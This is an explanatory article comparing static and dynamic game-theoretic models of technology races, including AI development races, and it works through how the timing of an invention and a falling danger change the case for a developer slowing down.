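# Static and dynamic models of technology races: how the date of invention changes the case for slowing down

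## What makes a race model static or dynamic?

A technology race is a contest in which several developers work towards the same invention and the first to complete it takes most or all of the reward. Economists have modelled such races since the 1960s, at first to understand patents. More recent models deal with inventions that could harm everyone, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and bear on whether a developer should slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). The models lead to conflicting conclusions about slowing down, partly because they treat time differently.

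Two laboratories, A and B, are racing to make the same invention. The winner gains 100 units and the loser gains nothing. The invention may also cause a catastrophe, in which case neither gains anything. If A slows down, it becomes more likely to lose. Slower work may also be more careful, which would make the invention less dangerous if A still wins. And the invention will probably arrive later, whoever makes it. A static race model can represent A's lower chance of winning and the extra care, but not the delay.

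### The quantities in a race

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a developer. When the outcome is uncertain, modellers calculate the expected payoff by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. If developer A has a 50 percent chance of winning, the winner's invention has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and A's payoff is 100 for winning without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, then A's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

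A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer can gain by being the only one to change. Suppose that each developer can work fast or slowly, that a fast developer is twice as likely to win as a slow one, and that the danger is 20 percent if the winner worked fast and 10 percent if it worked slowly. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | B works fast | B works slowly |
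|---|---|---|
| **A works fast** | A 40, B 40 | A 53, B 30 |
| **A works slowly** | A 30, B 53 | A 45, B 45 |

A does better by working fast whatever B does (40 against 30 if B works fast, 53 against 45 if B works slowly), and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to work fast, although both would be better off if both worked slowly. The model is static because the table includes no dates, so the payoffs would be the same whether slow work delayed the invention by a week or by a decade.

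A model that includes dates needs an arrival rate, which is the chance per year that the invention is completed, given that it has not been completed yet. One developer's rate is usually written q, and the combined rate of all developers Q. If the rate is constant, the chance that a laboratory working alone finishes within t years is 1 − e^(−qt). At a rate of 0.2 a year, that chance is 18 percent within one year and 63 percent within five.

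Race models rely heavily on two further results, which Vickers (1985) gives in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the classic models side by side. The expected wait until somebody succeeds is 1/Q, and a developer with rate q has a q/Q chance of being first. If A and B each have a rate of 0.2 a year, then the total rate Q is 0.4, the expected wait is two and a half years, and each has a 50% chance of being first.

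If A alone halves its rate to 0.1, its chance of winning drops to one third and the expected wait grows by ten months, to three years and four months. This is unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down while its rivals remain free to choose. A common rule is a speed limit that binds every developer. If it halved both rates, the odds would stay even and the expected wait would double to five years.

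The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99^12). The total is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Economists also use "hazard rate" for the chance of discovery, as Doraszelski (2003) does in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. Here, "arrival rate" refers to the invention and "hazard" to the catastrophe.

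The last factor is the discount rate, which measures how much less a developer values a later gain than an earlier one. At 5 percent a year, 100 units ten years from now are worth about 61 today. In the models that Vickers describes, with constant arrival rates, a prize V is worth qV/(r + Q) to a developer before research costs, where r is the discount rate, q is the developer's own arrival rate, and Q is the combined rate of all developers. If r is zero, this becomes qV/Q, the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, and the date of invention no longer affects the value.

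If we leave out both the catastrophe and discounting, a prize of 100 is worth 50 to each laboratory, whether both have a rate of 0.2 or both have a rate of 0.1. Adding a discount rate of 5 percent makes the prize worth about 44 to each when both have a rate of 0.2, and 40 when both have a rate of 0.1. Each laboratory has an even chance of winning in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the date of invention.

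### Three meanings of "dynamic"

A race model is dynamic if the date of invention affects payoffs, or if developers can revise their choices during the race, or both.

The simplest way for a race model to be dynamic is for its payoffs to depend on the date of invention. Discounting is enough to create this dependence, as the example above shows, and so is research spending that continues until someone finishes.

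Conditions may also change during the race. Safety knowledge, the accumulated research and preparation that lowers the danger of all later systems, may grow from year to year. The danger at date t, written p(t), is the probability that the invention causes a catastrophe if it arrives then. It might be 20 percent today and 10 percent in five years, or it might rise. A changing danger makes the date of invention matter, but the date also matters under discounting even if nothing else changes, because discounting always reduces the value of a later prize. A changing danger favors delay if p(t) is falling and counts against it if p(t) is rising.

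Finally, developers may observe each other and respond. A laboratory's plan is then a rule, such as "go slowly for as long as B does", instead of a single speed. Such a rule can make restraint worthwhile because it gives the rival a reason to hold back too. It can also fail, for instance if B's progress becomes visible only after B has a decisive lead.

A model can have dates in its payoffs even if developers don't react to each other. Each laboratory picks its speed once, taking the other's speed as given, and accounts for how faster work brings the invention date forward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) takes this type of approach. It holds the laboratories' research shares fixed and separates the effects of discounting, the shared hazard and the contest itself. Models can be called "timing alone" if dates matter and conditions may change but no developer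 reacts to another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also includes such reactions, with two firms that watch each other while a safety threshold rises at a fixed pace.

The distinction matters because, if timing alone is enough to change the advice from racing to slowing down, a developer has a reason for restraint that requires no treaty, trust or inspection of its rivals. If the advice changes only once developers can respond to each other, its reliability depends on how well they know what the others are doing.

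### The patent-race models

Most of these tools come from the economics of patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) had each firm make a single investment at the start of the race. The investment determines the arrival rate of the firm's invention, but the actual date is random, and the first firm to invent wins the prize. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller. The invention still comes earlier on average, because more firms are working on it.

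Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation*, so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds. Each firm then works faster the more rivals it has, which reverses Loury's finding. Reinganum (1982) explained why in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. Extra rivals lower a firm's expected reward in both models, but in Lee and Wilde's model they also lower its expected costs, because the race ends sooner. In these simple models, whether competition speeds up a firm therefore depends on when it pays for research.

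The suspicion that races go too fast predates the concern with catastrophe. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research can push innovation beyond what is best for society. Loury likewise found that firms invest too much for any given number of competitors. Each firm ignores how its own spending reduces the others' chances of winning, so the argument does not depend on the technology being dangerous.

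Reinganum called these models static because each firm in them makes one choice. But the firms discount the prize and so care when it arrives, which means the models are not static in the sense that matters for slowing down. Her own model lets each firm choose a path of effort over time, yet the date of success matters less in it, because she assumed that the prize has the same present value whenever a firm wins it and discounted only the costs. In her equilibrium, firms speed up as time passes.

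Vickers traced this acceleration to the undiscounted prize and the finite planning horizon. (Reinganum called the end of the horizon "Doomsday", but it is only the date at which firms give up, not a catastrophe they cause.) When Vickers discounted both the prize and the costs and moved the horizon far into the future, the firms settled on one constant speed, as in a special case of Lee and Wilde's model. With constant arrival rates, past effort does not affect a firm's current chance of success. If nobody has succeeded by tomorrow, the firms will face the same race as today and the best speed will be the same, so the freedom to change course is worth little. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, described "stationary races", in which all firms are equally placed until the contest suddenly ends.

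A firm can be ahead or behind only if past work counts. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let a firm's arrival rate rise with its experience and let firms respond to each other. In their starkest example, both firms would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. The firm that began earlier, even by a moment, is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable despite the competition, and from then on it will certainly stay. Its rival foresees this and drops out at the start. This result depends on the follower having no way to overtake. A real race is possible if research has several stages, because the follower may complete one by luck and take the lead. It is also possible if firms see each other's efforts only after a lag, because the follower may catch up before the leader can respond.

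Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves as though it had no rival. That model had no uncertainty. When Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty*, both players could stay in contention. The leader worked harder than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap closed.

Doraszelski later found the opposite pattern. In his model, accumulated knowledge keeps adding to a firm's chance of discovery, so a firm with a large stock of it can ease off, and under some conditions the follower works harder than the leader. The case he had in mind was the Human Genome Project, which brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998 to be the first to sequence the human genome. Whether a laboratory gives up or speeds up when its rival pulls ahead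 therefore depends on how much past work contributes to success and on whether a follower can still overtake.

None of these patent-race models includes a shared catastrophe, in which one firm's success destroys the prize for everybody. A losing firm forfeits only its research spending, and may still earn an imitator's profit. A later invention means later profits and, where firms pay for research as they go, a longer period of research spending, but never a safer invention. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added danger in 2016 by modeling developers who give up safety for speed, but Fudenberg and Koh classify their race as static.

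## What do static models say about slowing down?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a static model of a dangerous race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), and several later authors have extended the model. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions lower a team's score, which is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

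A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. If the winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's expected payoff is s and a loser's is (1 − e)s.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

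Suppose A has a capability of 0.8, B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If both chose total safety, A would win and receive a payoff of 1, while B would receive 0.5. But B could overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. A could then regain the lead by cutting its own safety a little, B could cut again, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet.

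It stops when B no longer gains by overtaking. Write Δ for the gap between the two capabilities, 0.2 in this case. If A chooses safety s, B can win only with a safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to B. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. B therefore stays behind if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A wants as much safety as it can have without losing the lead, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.4. B chooses 0.2, which gives both teams a score of 0.4, and we can assume that the more capable team wins a tie. The chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. A's expected payoff is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, less than half of what each would get if both took every precaution. (Equilibria with even less safety also exist. If B takes fewer precautions, A must cut its own to stay ahead, and B cannot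 then gain by changing back alone. The formula gives the safest equilibrium.)

Restraint by one team alone works badly here. If A raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 while B stays at 0.2, B wins, the chance of catastrophe rises from 60 to 80 percent, and A's payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.1. If B alone becomes more careful, A still wins with a safety of 0.4, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 60 percent. A rule that forced both teams to take every precaution would remove the danger and leave both better off.

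### More enmity, more teams and more information

Enmity has a large effect in this example. If it rises from 0.5 to 1, A's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 80 percent. If enmity instead falls to 0.2, A can take every precaution, because B would rather lose to a safe rival than win with a dangerous AI.

To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins, which always makes the race safer. They also varied what the teams know. With μ set to 1, their formulas give the following chances of catastrophe.

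| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cannot tell how close its rivals are can expect a small cut in safety to improve its chance of winning only slightly. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must take risks to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams and on μ.

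More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favoring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit. Such a promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose A and B each pledge half of the prize to causes that both value 80 percent as much as keeping the money. In the example above,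 A's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both expected payoffs also rise, A's from 0.4 to 0.65 and B's from 0.2 to 0.47.

### Where the date is missing

Bova and colleagues describe capability as how quickly a team could develop the AI without safety precautions, but the score is only used to compare the teams. If A and B had capabilities of 10.8 and 10.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, both could presumably finish much sooner, yet the gap would still be 0.2, A would still choose a safety of 0.4, and every payoff would be the same.

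The two payoffs, s and (1 − e)s, do not depend on the date, so a prize in thirty years is worth as much as one next year. The danger, 1 − s, does not depend on the date either, so a team that took the same precautions would face the same danger even if researchers elsewhere had spent ten years learning how to make such systems safer. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a race may take some time, but only because time lets the ratchet operate. They note a "dynamic process" for reaching the outcome as a possible refinement but do not develop it.

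### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a budget instead of a score. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

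When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. More firms also led to earlier invention in Loury's patent race, but the earlier date did no harm in that model.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which doom becomes so likely that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even above this number because, as Dziuda explained in an account by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that stays out still suffers the doom that others cause, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

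Firms can have reason to race even when they would all prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 40 percent. Even the winner's expected value is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race has an expected value of −80. If it joins as one of four equal competitors and its entry leaves the danger unchanged, its expected value is −65. Joining is better by 15 because it gives the firm a one-in-four chance at the winner's expected gain of 60.

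Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. With many firms, more resources raise the risk.

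Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint than Armstrong and colleagues. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

Fudenberg and Koh call this model static because the firms make "once-and-for-all decisions". But it includes arrival times, and it would still be dynamic if the arrival date affected payoffs. The paper's abstract does not say whether it does. It describes payoffs in terms of the value of achieving AGI and the risk of doom, and does not mention discounting or any other gain or loss from the date. If the firms discount future profits, as Loury's did, the date affects their payoffs, but this only gives them a reason to hurry. The abstract attributes lower risk to the firms' safety spending,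 not to the passing of time.

### When any competitor can cause the catastrophe

In both of these models, the danger comes from the winner. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead considers technologies that any competitor can make dangerous. His first example is the wartime atomic bomb, which some physicists feared could ignite the atmosphere.

Each player decides how loosely to restrict its own version of the technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends on the loosest choice. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α, where α measures how decisive an advantage in power is. Each player gets −1 from a catastrophe, 0 from losing and π from winning.

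A player with tighter restrictions than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival's looser restrictions still determine the danger. In any equilibrium without randomized choices, all players therefore choose equally loose restrictions, even if they value the prize differently. The player who values the prize most determines how cautious the group can be. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if α is high enough.

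In Polborn's worked example the danger rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, unless the players drop all restrictions, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where N is the number of players and π is the highest value that any of them puts on winning. Take two players who value winning at 0.1, a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If α is 3, the probability is about 7 percent. If α is 30, so that a small advantage in power nearly decides the contest, it is about 42 percent. Each player's expected payoff is then about −0.39, although very tight restrictions on both sides would have given each of them close to 0.05.

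With five players instead of two, the probability falls from 42 to 32 percent. Polborn found that two competitors are the worst case as long as nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found that extra teams add danger. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe. In Armstrong's model, a careless team does harm only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers everyone even if it would have lost. Adding players does not reduce that danger, but it makes a small increase in power less likely to win the prize.

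Polborn's main model does not include time. The players move simultaneously, and x describes what they allow the technology to do, not when they finish it.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The table of fast and slow work in the previous section is an example. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the same structure in the case for racing and disputes it. Root (2026) begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes cumulative risks to both.

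Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has argued that the payoffs may be different from the start. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she objected to the idea that coordination always means getting people to act against their own interests. People don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Likewise, there is no deep economic reason to build a machine that would probably destroy its maker, though people may still build one by mistake. In Time the following year, she pointed out that a country can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Rushing can then be the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about their own side. Whether it is depends largely on how much safety a developer gains by going slower.

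The earlier table can show this if we change only the danger of fast work and keep the danger of slow work at 10 percent. Each figure below is one developer's expected payoff.

| Danger of fast work | Fast against a fast rival | Slow against a fast rival | Fast against a slow rival | Slow against a slow rival | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 53 | 45 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
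| 35% | 33 | 30 | 43 | 45 | The same as the rival |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 33 | 45 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

Only the 20 percent case is a prisoner's dilemma. At 35 percent, each developer wants to go slowly if it is confident that the other will, so assurance is enough to slow both down and neither has to give anything up. At 50 percent, each developer does better by going slowly even if its rival races. *Racing to the precipice* also allows for this, since B stops trying to overtake A once winning would take too great a risk.

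Grace reports a common objection, that if careful developers hold back, reckless ones will win the race. The table partly supports it. Suppose that B's AI would be very dangerous at any speed, while fast work by A carries a danger of only 20 percent. The figures in the first row still describe A's choice, and A should race. A's choice depends on how much its own danger falls when it slows down, so people who disagree about that will disagree about which game they are playing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay that builds on Grace's argument, lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace keeps to a modest version of her claim, that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

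### What the advice depends on

In these models, a developer has little reason to slow down alone unless fast work is very dangerous to the developer itself, or its rivals will also slow down if it credibly commits to doing so. Otherwise it gives up some of its chance of winning, and the world may be no safer. A rule that applies to all developers works better because it removes the advantage of being reckless. Making winning less valuable compared with losing also works better than slowing down alone.

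This advice assumes that slowing down improves safety only through the precautions developers take in their own work. Suppose A's restraint lets B win, but the invention still arrives a year later than if both had raced. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, that extra year has no value, because B's invention is exactly as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier, whatever others have learned in the meantime.

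## How can the date of invention alone change the advice?

Suppose that an invention is less dangerous the later it is made, whoever makes it. A developer may then gain from slowing down even if its own work becomes no more careful and its rival keeps racing. The two-developer model below, which is not from the literature, illustrates this. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real technology.

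### A race between two developers

Two developers have constant arrival rates q₁ and q₂, which add up to Q. Each sets its rate once, at the start, and neither reacts to the other. Developer 1 wins with probability q₁/Q whatever the date of invention, because if one of them succeeds in a given month, the chance that it is developer 1 depends only on the two rates. Loury's patent race has the same property. A firm's chance of having won by a certain date is its share of the total rate multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by then.

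The danger at date t is

p(t) = p₀e^(−st),

where p₀ is the danger today and s is the rate at which it falls, perhaps because safety knowledge accumulates. With p₀ = 0.6 and s = 0.25 a year, the danger is 60 percent today, 47 percent after one year and 17 percent after five.

Nobody knows the date of invention in advance. The overall chance of catastrophe, P, is therefore the average danger across all possible dates, weighted by how likely the invention is to arrive at each of them:

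P = ∫₀^∞ Qe^(−Qt) × p₀e^(−st) dt = p₀Q/(Q + s).

If Q is much larger than s, the invention usually arrives before the danger has fallen much, so P is close to p₀. If Q is much smaller than s, most of the danger has gone by the time anyone succeeds.

The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both get −C. A payoff of 0 stands for never having the invention at all, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than that. If developer 1 wins with probability w, its payoff without a catastrophe averages 0.5 + 0.5w. Its expected payoff is

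(1 − P)(0.5 + 0.5w) − PC.

### What developer 1 gains by slowing down

Suppose each developer can work fast, at a rate of 0.25 a year, or slowly, at half that rate. The last row of the table shows what happens if the danger is instead 40 percent at every date, as in a static model.

| | Both fast | Only developer 1 slow | Only developer 2 slow | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 2 years | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months | 4 years |
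| Developer 1's chance of winning | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of catastrophe, falling danger | 40% | 36% | 36% | 30% |
| Developer 1's payoff, falling danger | 0.45 − 0.40C | 0.427 − 0.36C | 0.533 − 0.36C | 0.525 − 0.30C |
| Developer 1's payoff, danger fixed at 40% | 0.45 − 0.40C | 0.40 − 0.40C | 0.50 − 0.40C | 0.45 − 0.40C |

With falling danger, developer 1 loses about 0.023 by slowing down alone, because it is less likely to win. But the chance of catastrophe drops by four percentage points, which is worth 0.04C. Slowing down is therefore the better choice once C exceeds about 0.58, even if the catastrophe would be less bad than winning would be good.

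With the danger fixed at 40 percent, developer 1 loses 0.05 by slowing down alone. Slowing down does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the loss and the advice are the same for every value of C. A common rule that slowed both developers would achieve nothing either, because the odds and the danger would stay the same.

The falling danger also changes which game the developers are playing. If C is below about 0.14, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.14 and 0.58, each wants to do the same as the other, and above 0.58, each does better by going slowly whatever the other does. In the previous section's table, the developers moved through the same three games as fast work became more dangerous to the developer doing it. In this model, slow work is no more careful than fast work, so the change comes only from the later date.

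The rival's speed also matters. If developer 2 works at a rate of 1 a year, four times as fast as developer 1, then developer 1 can delay the expected date by only about a month by halving its rate, which is worthwhile only if C exceeds 1.9. If developer 2 works at a rate of only 0.1, the same choice delays the date by about 19 months and is worthwhile for nearly any positive C. Slowing down alone is therefore most useful to a developer whose own work largely determines when the invention arrives, usually the leader.

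### The marginal condition

A developer can also slow down by a small amount instead of halving its rate. Write b for the loser's payoff, which is 0.5 in the example, and M for developer 1's average payoff without a catastrophe, which is b + (1 − b)q₁/Q. Developer 1's expected payoff is then (1 − P)M − PC. Differentiating this with respect to q₁ shows that a small cut in speed pays if

(M + C) × p₀s/(Q + s)² > (1 − P)(1 − b) × q₂/Q².

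The left side is the gain from a later date. The term p₀s/(Q + s)² is how quickly the chance of catastrophe falls as developer 1 slows down. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth M + C to the developer, who escapes the loss C and receives M on average instead.

The right side is the loss from a lower chance of winning. The term q₂/Q² is how quickly developer 1's chance of winning falls. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 − b, but only if there is no catastrophe, and the probability of no catastrophe is 1 − P.

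When both rates are 0.25, the gain from slowing down is 0.267 × (0.75 + C) per unit of speed and the loss is 0.3. A small cut is therefore worthwhile once C exceeds 0.375. Halving the rate requires a C of 0.58 because each further cut reduces the chance of winning by more than the one before. Between these values of C, developer 1 should slow down a little but not by half.

The right side also shows why the loser's payoff matters. If the loser gets nothing, developer 1 should halve its rate only if C exceeds about 2.2. If the loser gets more than 68 percent of the winner's prize, developer 1 should do so even when C is zero, because a safer invention is then worth more to it than a better chance of being first. Reinganum found a similar effect in a patent race without danger. When imitators could earn more from a rival's invention, firms did less research until the very end of the planning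 period.

### How fast the danger must fall

If s is zero, the left side of the marginal condition is zero, and slowing down cannot pay. If s is negative, the danger rises with time and the later date becomes a further cost. (When danger rises for some years and then falls, the effect depends on which dates the delay involves.)

But a faster fall does not always strengthen the case for slowing down. The next table keeps today's danger at 60 percent and varies s.

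| Rate at which danger falls (s) | Catastrophe, both fast | Catastrophe, developer 1 slow | Halving pays if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | Never pays |
| 0.05 | 55% | 53% | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 36% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 26% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 2.24 |

When the danger falls slowly, an extra eight months makes little difference. When it falls very quickly, most of it is gone before the invention arrives, even if both developers race. The case for one developer slowing down on its own is strongest when the danger falls at a rate between these two.

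Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found the same pattern in a model with no race. A single decision-maker chooses when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to maximize how long people now alive can expect to live. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If safety work reduces that risk by 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once, because people would die of other causes while waiting for a small improvement. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent a year, because the work is soon done.

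*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a similar result for competing laboratories. The value of a month (the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay) first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. More productive research removes a larger share of the remaining hazard each month, but it also leaves less hazard for an extra month to remove.

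In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, faster safety progress consistently favors restraint. It widens the range of conditions under which two firms can keep to a safe pace in equilibrium, and narrows the range in which they can race. The difference probably comes from how danger arises. In their model, danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and a firm at full speed always advances faster than safety does. Unlike in the two-developer model, the danger therefore never fades while the firms race.

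### Discounting and the case for hurrying

So far the developers have valued a prize equally whenever it came. Now suppose that they discount later payoffs at a rate r, and set C to zero, so that a catastrophe costs them only the prize. To leave out the contest, suppose also that they choose Q together. Their joint value, per unit of the combined prize, is

Q/(Q + r) − p₀Q/(Q + r + s).

The first term is what the prize would be worth without any danger. The second is the expected loss from a catastrophe. Delay shrinks both terms because the prize is discounted, but it shrinks the second faster because the danger also falls.

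If s is zero, the joint value becomes (1 − p₀)Q/(Q + r), which rises with Q. At a discount rate of 5 percent and a danger of 60 percent, it is 0.364 when Q is 0.5 and 0.333 when Q is 0.25. The pair should therefore work as fast as it can, even though no rival threatens it and the invention is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, because waiting would postpone the gain without making it safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise finds that, in its calibrated race, neither racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development if laboratories learn nothing about safety over time. The case for delay is even weaker in that model because some of the hazard builds up for as long as the race lasts.

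With s back at 0.25, the joint value is 0.534 when Q is 0.5 and 0.561 when Q is 0.25, so the pair prefers to go slowly. The best Q for the pair is about 0.23 a year, which gives an expected wait of 4.4 years, compared with two years when Q is 0.5. If r were zero, the pair would always gain by waiting longer, because the danger would keep falling and the prize would lose no value.

In general, the pair has a reason to hold back if p₀s is greater than r(1 − p₀). At the start, waiting lowers the danger by p₀s, or 15 percentage points a year. In exchange, the pair gives up r(1 − p₀), or 2 percent of the prize a year, because the prize has a 40 percent chance of surviving and loses 5 percent of its value annually. At these values of p₀ and r, some delay is justified even if the danger falls by only a little more than 3 percent a year.

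If the pair could choose an exact date instead of a rate, it would wait until the danger had fallen to r/(r + s). In the example, the danger falls to that level, 17 percent, after 5.1 years. A more impatient pair would accept a more dangerous invention.

Discounting also makes unilateral restraint less attractive. At 5 percent a year, developer 1 should halve its rate only if C exceeds about 0.83, compared with 0.58 without discounting. A later invention is still safer, but the delay lowers the present value of both the prize and avoiding the catastrophe.

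### If the invention is worth less than nothing

An impatient developer wants good things sooner and bad things later. Whether discounting encourages speed therefore depends on whether the invention is worth having.

With the danger again fixed at 40 percent, the invention is worth 0.45 − 0.4C to the average developer when it arrives, which is positive if C is below 1.125. If C is zero, this value is 0.45. Discounted at 5 percent a year, it is 0.409 when both developers work fast and 0.375 when both work slowly, so the pair prefers the fast race. If C is 2.25, the value on arrival is −0.45, and the discounted values are −0.409 and −0.375. The pair then prefers the slow race, and would do best never to finish.

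A developer acting alone may still hurry. With C at 2.25, developer 1 gets −0.409 if both work fast and −0.441 if it alone slows down. Slowing down alone leaves it worse off unless C exceeds 5.25. So when C is between 1.125 and 5.25, each developer rushes towards an invention that both would prefer to put off forever. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same kind of race once the number of firms passes a critical level. Above 5.25, a developer does better by slowing down alone, but only because this delays a possible catastrophe without making it less likely.

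A static model can imply that an invention has a negative expected value and should not be built. The game in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has a fixed probability of doom and no dates. If both sides pause, nobody builds the technology and both get zero. A side that expects its rival to pause should therefore pause too if building alone has a negative expected value. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this is true whenever the probability of doom is above 10 percent. Pausing makes sense in this game because it means the technology is never built. If the pause only delayed an equally dangerous invention by ten years, it would have no value unless the players discounted the future.

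*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a similar all-or-nothing choice when safety makes no progress. Without discounting, it is best to launch at once if the initial risk is below 97 percent, and never to launch if it is above that. The threshold is this high because Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the threshold falls to about 44 percent.

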